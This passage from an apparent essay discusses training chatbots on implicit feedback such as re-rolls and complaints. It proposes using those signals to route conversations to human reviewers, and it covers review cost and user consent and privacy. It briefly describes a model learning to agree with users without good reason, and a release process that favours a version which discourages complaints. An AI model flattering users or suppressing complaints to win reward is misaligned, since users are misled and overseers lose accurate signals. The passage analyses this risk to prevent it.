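The most cautious proposal is to remove user reactions from the reward and use them to choose which conversations people review. Reviewers read answers that users re-rolled or complained about, decide what went wrong, and then write new tests, training examples or instructions for annotators. The optimiser never receives the reactions, so it can't learn to optimise for them, and a misleading re-roll wastes a little of a reviewer's time without changing the chatbot.

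Even a noisy signal helps reviewers find failures. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, a reviewer who read 100 re-rolled answers would find about 55 failures, compared with about 25 in 100 answers chosen at random.

Meta repaired its Hindi conversations in much this way, although Nie and colleagues don't say whether complaints first revealed the fault. In live traffic, the chatbot replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and sometimes added translations nobody had requested. The reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages, so stronger training against it could have made things worse. The team built training examples from the failures and collected new preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%. These effects are much larger than the 2–3%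 changes Cursor reported for its live training, though a clear fault on a difficult test set leaves more room for improvement.

OpenAI similarly describes, in its system card for GPT-5.5, using real conversations with identifying details removed to estimate before release how often the model will produce disallowed content. A developer could use the same method to estimate how often a model will agree with users without good reason.

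Diagnosis takes far more labour than automatic training. Chai's users re-roll about 14 million answers a day. A hundred reviewers, each reading one a minute for eight hours, would get through 48,000, or 0.3%. The repairs take days or weeks, while Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours. A developer that relies on diagnosis also gives up most of the small improvements that a reward model can extract from millions of weak signals but no reviewer would notice in a single conversation.

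Reviewers who rely on complaints also miss bad answers that users don't complain about. In the same example, 140 of the 250 bad answers drew no re-roll. The team therefore also has to read a random sample of conversations without complaints, preferably with experts who can spot problems the user couldn't.

Release decisions can also bring back the pressure to please users. Suppose a team prepares eight repaired versions of a model and releases the one that draws the fewest complaints in an A/B test. This is best-of-eight selection applied to whole models, and it will favour a version that discourages people from complaining. It is much weaker than reinforcement learning because there are only eight candidates, but a team that does this every month for years is still optimising for fewer complaints. Reviewers need the authority to reject a version that users prefer.

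### Consent and privacy

Users who press "retry" mostly want another answer, unlike those who press thumbs-up, who know they are giving an opinion. Meta removes high-risk identifiers from conversations before annotation and training, and OpenAI says that its use of de-identified traffic complies with its privacy policy. Such measures make it harder to recognise a person, but they are no substitute for telling users that leaving a conversation can become a training label. The story of someone's divorce is also no less private to them once their name is removed. Safeguards against the risks of optimising on implicit feedback can themselves conflict with privacy. Diagnosis requires people to read conversations that a classifier could have processed without anyone seeing them, hindsight feedback requires the company to follow users after they have left the chat, and personal profiles require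 it to link each user's conversations. Asking permission for each of these uses would be fairer, but the chatbot would learn less from people who refuse, who may differ from those who agree.
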